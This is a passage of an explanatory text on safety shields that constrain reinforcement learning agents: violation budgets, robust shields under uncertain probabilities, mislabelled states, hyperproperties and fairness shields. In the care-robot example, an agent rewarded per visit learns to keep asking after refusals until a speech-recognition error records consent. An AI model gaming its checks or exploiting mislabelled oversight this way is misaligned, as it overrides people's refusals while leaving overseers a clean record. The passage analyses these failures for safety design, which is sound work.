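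A shield can instead limit the risk of the whole run, but it then loses an advantage of ordinary shields, which guarantee safety without interfering with any safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can always do both when the permitted probability of a violation is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the permitted probability is 50%, and chance takes a robot to a north or a south crossing with equal probability. At either crossing, it can wait, or drive across and certainly break a rule.

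A policy that drives only at the north crossing is safe by this standard, and so is one that drives only at the south crossing. A shield that does not interfere with either policy must allow driving at both crossings. It then also allows a policy that drives at whichever crossing the robot reaches, and that policy breaks the rule every time. The shield cannot tell these policies apart because the robot reaches only one crossing on any run.

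The difficulty disappears if the agent commits to a plan in advance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a "violation budget" to divide among the possible next states. The expected budget must never grow. The robot could assign a budget of 1 to the north crossing and 0 to the south, which averages 0.5. It may then drive at the north crossing but must wait at the south. The paper proves that every policy that obeys this shield is safe. Under mild assumptions, and if the program computes the risks exactly, the agent can also earn as much reward as under any safe policy.

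A budget of violations is reasonable for some norms, such as a duty to be punctual. But applied to a prohibition on hitting people, it would let the robot hit someone whenever the reward was high enough, until the budget ran out.

### Uncertain probabilities

All these calculations need the transition probabilities, which designers seldom know. A program can estimate them from data, but an estimate may be too low. A robust shield therefore uses an interval for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield, which assumes the best value, allows it.

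Narrow confidence intervals can take a lot of data. Suppose a robot has tried an action N times without a violation, and the designer wants 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.1%. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05) / 2N) for a single probability. Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million trials. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, takes only about 3,700 trials in this case. A guarantee for the whole model takes more data, because all the intervals must hold at once.

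Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields computed from simple estimates, in tests that included versions of Pac-Man and a media-streaming task. They used 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety, although the agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level, but with few samples the agents earned less, and sometimes the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. With more data, the results approached those of a shield computed from the true probabilities.

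If the agent collects the data itself, a cautious shield can stop it from ever learning that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield at 5% of steps and pick any action at random. In two of their five test environments, agents without this freedom failed to find better routes. Such exploration may be tolerable for a norm about punctuality, but a robot should not push people to learn how they react.

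Caution doesn't always make the agent safer. In a test with aircraft, the robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it had explored early, because less familiar routes had wider intervals and so looked more dangerous.

### When a label is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the model must cover at least all of the real system's safety-relevant behaviour. The kerb robot's shield assumed that green phases last at least two steps. If an approaching ambulance can cut a green phase short and the model omits this, the robot may be on the road when the light turns red.

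A shield also works only if states are labelled correctly. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. The problem is worse for labels such as *harm* or *consent*, which no sensor measures directly.

Consider a care robot that may enter a patient's room only with consent, G(enter → consent). It asks at the door, and speech recognition software sets the label. A patient answers, "Don't come in", but the software misses the first word and sets *consent* to true. The two traces are then:

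- recorded: {door, consent} enter
- correct: {door} enter

The shield allows the robot to enter because the recorded trace satisfies the formula, even though the correct trace is a bad prefix. The formula and the shield are both correct, but the guarantee applies only to the recorded trace, so it does not protect the patient's privacy, which depends on the correct trace.

Suppose that the software mistakes 2% of refusals for consent and that these errors are independent. If the robot hears five refusals a day, the probability of at least one unlawful entry within 30 days is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. Learning can make this worse, because a robot rewarded for each completed visit may learn to keep asking after a refusal. Over 35 refusals, the chance that at least one is mistaken for consent is just over 50%. The robot has then learned to exploit a labelling error, and the recorded trace contains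 no violation that a designer could penalise.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the strict division into safe and unsafe actions with probabilities based on noisy sensor readings. This helps if the software reports how sure it is that it heard consent, but not if a patient says "come in" after being asked 35 times. In that case, the software may have heard every word correctly, and whether the answer counts as consent depends on what the norm means.

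### Norms that compare runs

A bank's lending software must not treat men and women differently. In one run, a man with a credit score of 620 gets a loan, and in another, a woman with the same score is refused. If the bank may decide either way at 620, neither run violates the norm by itself, and only comparing the two reveals the violation.

No set of allowed traces can express such a norm, so it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) explains that a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and that a system satisfies it if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of those sets. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every subset of P.

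*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduces HyperLTL, which extends LTL with statements about several traces at once. The bank's rule could read: for all traces t and t′,

G(score_t = score_t′ → (loan_t ↔ loan_t′)).

A norm can require that two applicants receive the same decision at every step where their scores match. The finite beginnings of two runs, one for each applicant, are enough to prove a violation, because nothing later can undo a step with equal scores and different decisions. But a shield that acts on one run has only one of the two runs needed for the comparison.

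If the same software handles all applications one after another, a designer can treat the whole sequence as a single trace. "Never decide differently from an earlier case with the same score" is then a safety property, and a shield with a record of past decisions can enforce it. The first decision at each score binds all later ones, even if it was bad. The shield also cannot compare a decision with one the software never made. If no man with a score of 620 has applied, the record does not show how the software would have treated one.

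### Fairness over a fixed number of decisions

Quotas compare groups rather than individuals. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a company in a bilingual country that hires staff one at a time and wants a balanced team. A program recommends whether to accept each applicant, and the shield can overrule it but incurs a penalty for doing so. One rule the shield enforces, demographic parity, limits the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The rule is a safety property because the limit applies after a fixed number of decisions, T, when anyone can check whether the company has broken it.

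The program computes the shield backwards from the last decision. It assigns a final record a cost of 0 if the acceptance rates are close enough and an infinite cost if they are not. For each earlier record, it averages over the possible next applicants and chooses the option with the lower expected cost, either following the recommendation or changing it for an added cost. A record with infinite cost is like a state outside the winning region. The program only needs to track the number of applicants and acceptances in each of the two groups, so it runs in polynomial rather than exponential time. If its estimate of who will apply is wrong, the shield's changes may have a higher total cost than necessary, but the final rates still meet the limit.

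Suppose T is 100 and the acceptance rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points. After 99 decisions, the company has accepted 25 of 50 applicants from group A and 20 of 49 from group B. If the last applicant belongs to group A, accepting them would bring the rates to 26/51 and 20/49, a difference of 10.2 points. The shield must therefore reject this applicant, however well qualified they are. An identical applicant who came earlier might have got the job, so enforcing equality between groups can mean treating individuals unequally. Rejecting everybody would also satisfy the rule, and only the penalty for overruling the program keeps the shield from doing this.

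Cano and colleagues tested their shields on decision programs trained on four datasets, including records of bank customers and criminal defendants. Without a shield, the programs violated demographic parity in 44% of cases and equal opportunity in 65%. Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates among qualified applicants only. With a shield, the programs never violated either rule at the end of the T decisions.

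Some of these violations may reflect chance rather than bias. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a decision-maker can be fair on average and still produce biased results over a short period. If a coin toss decides each of 100 applications, 50 from each group, the acceptance rates differ by more than 10 points in about 27% of runs. A fairness shield corrects such runs too, which is right if the norm requires balanced outcomes but unnecessary if it only forbids discrimination.

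With a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity reduced the programs' accuracy by less than 9% in every test. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by less than that on some datasets, but by more than 50% on German credit data with gender as the protected attribute.

Fairness in each period does not guarantee fairness over several periods. Suppose a company rejects everyone in its first 50 decisions, one applicant from group A and 49 from group B. In the next 50 it accepts everyone, 49 from group A and one from group B. The acceptance rates are equal within each period, but overall the company accepted 98% of group A and 2% of group B. Cano and colleagues therefore also designed a shield that recomputes its plan at the start of each period, taking all earlier decisions into account. It kept every test run fair over ten periods of 50 decisions, but it cannot guarantee fairness after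 every possible sequence of earlier decisions. When few members of a group have applied, a single decision can shift the group's acceptance rate by more than the rule allows.
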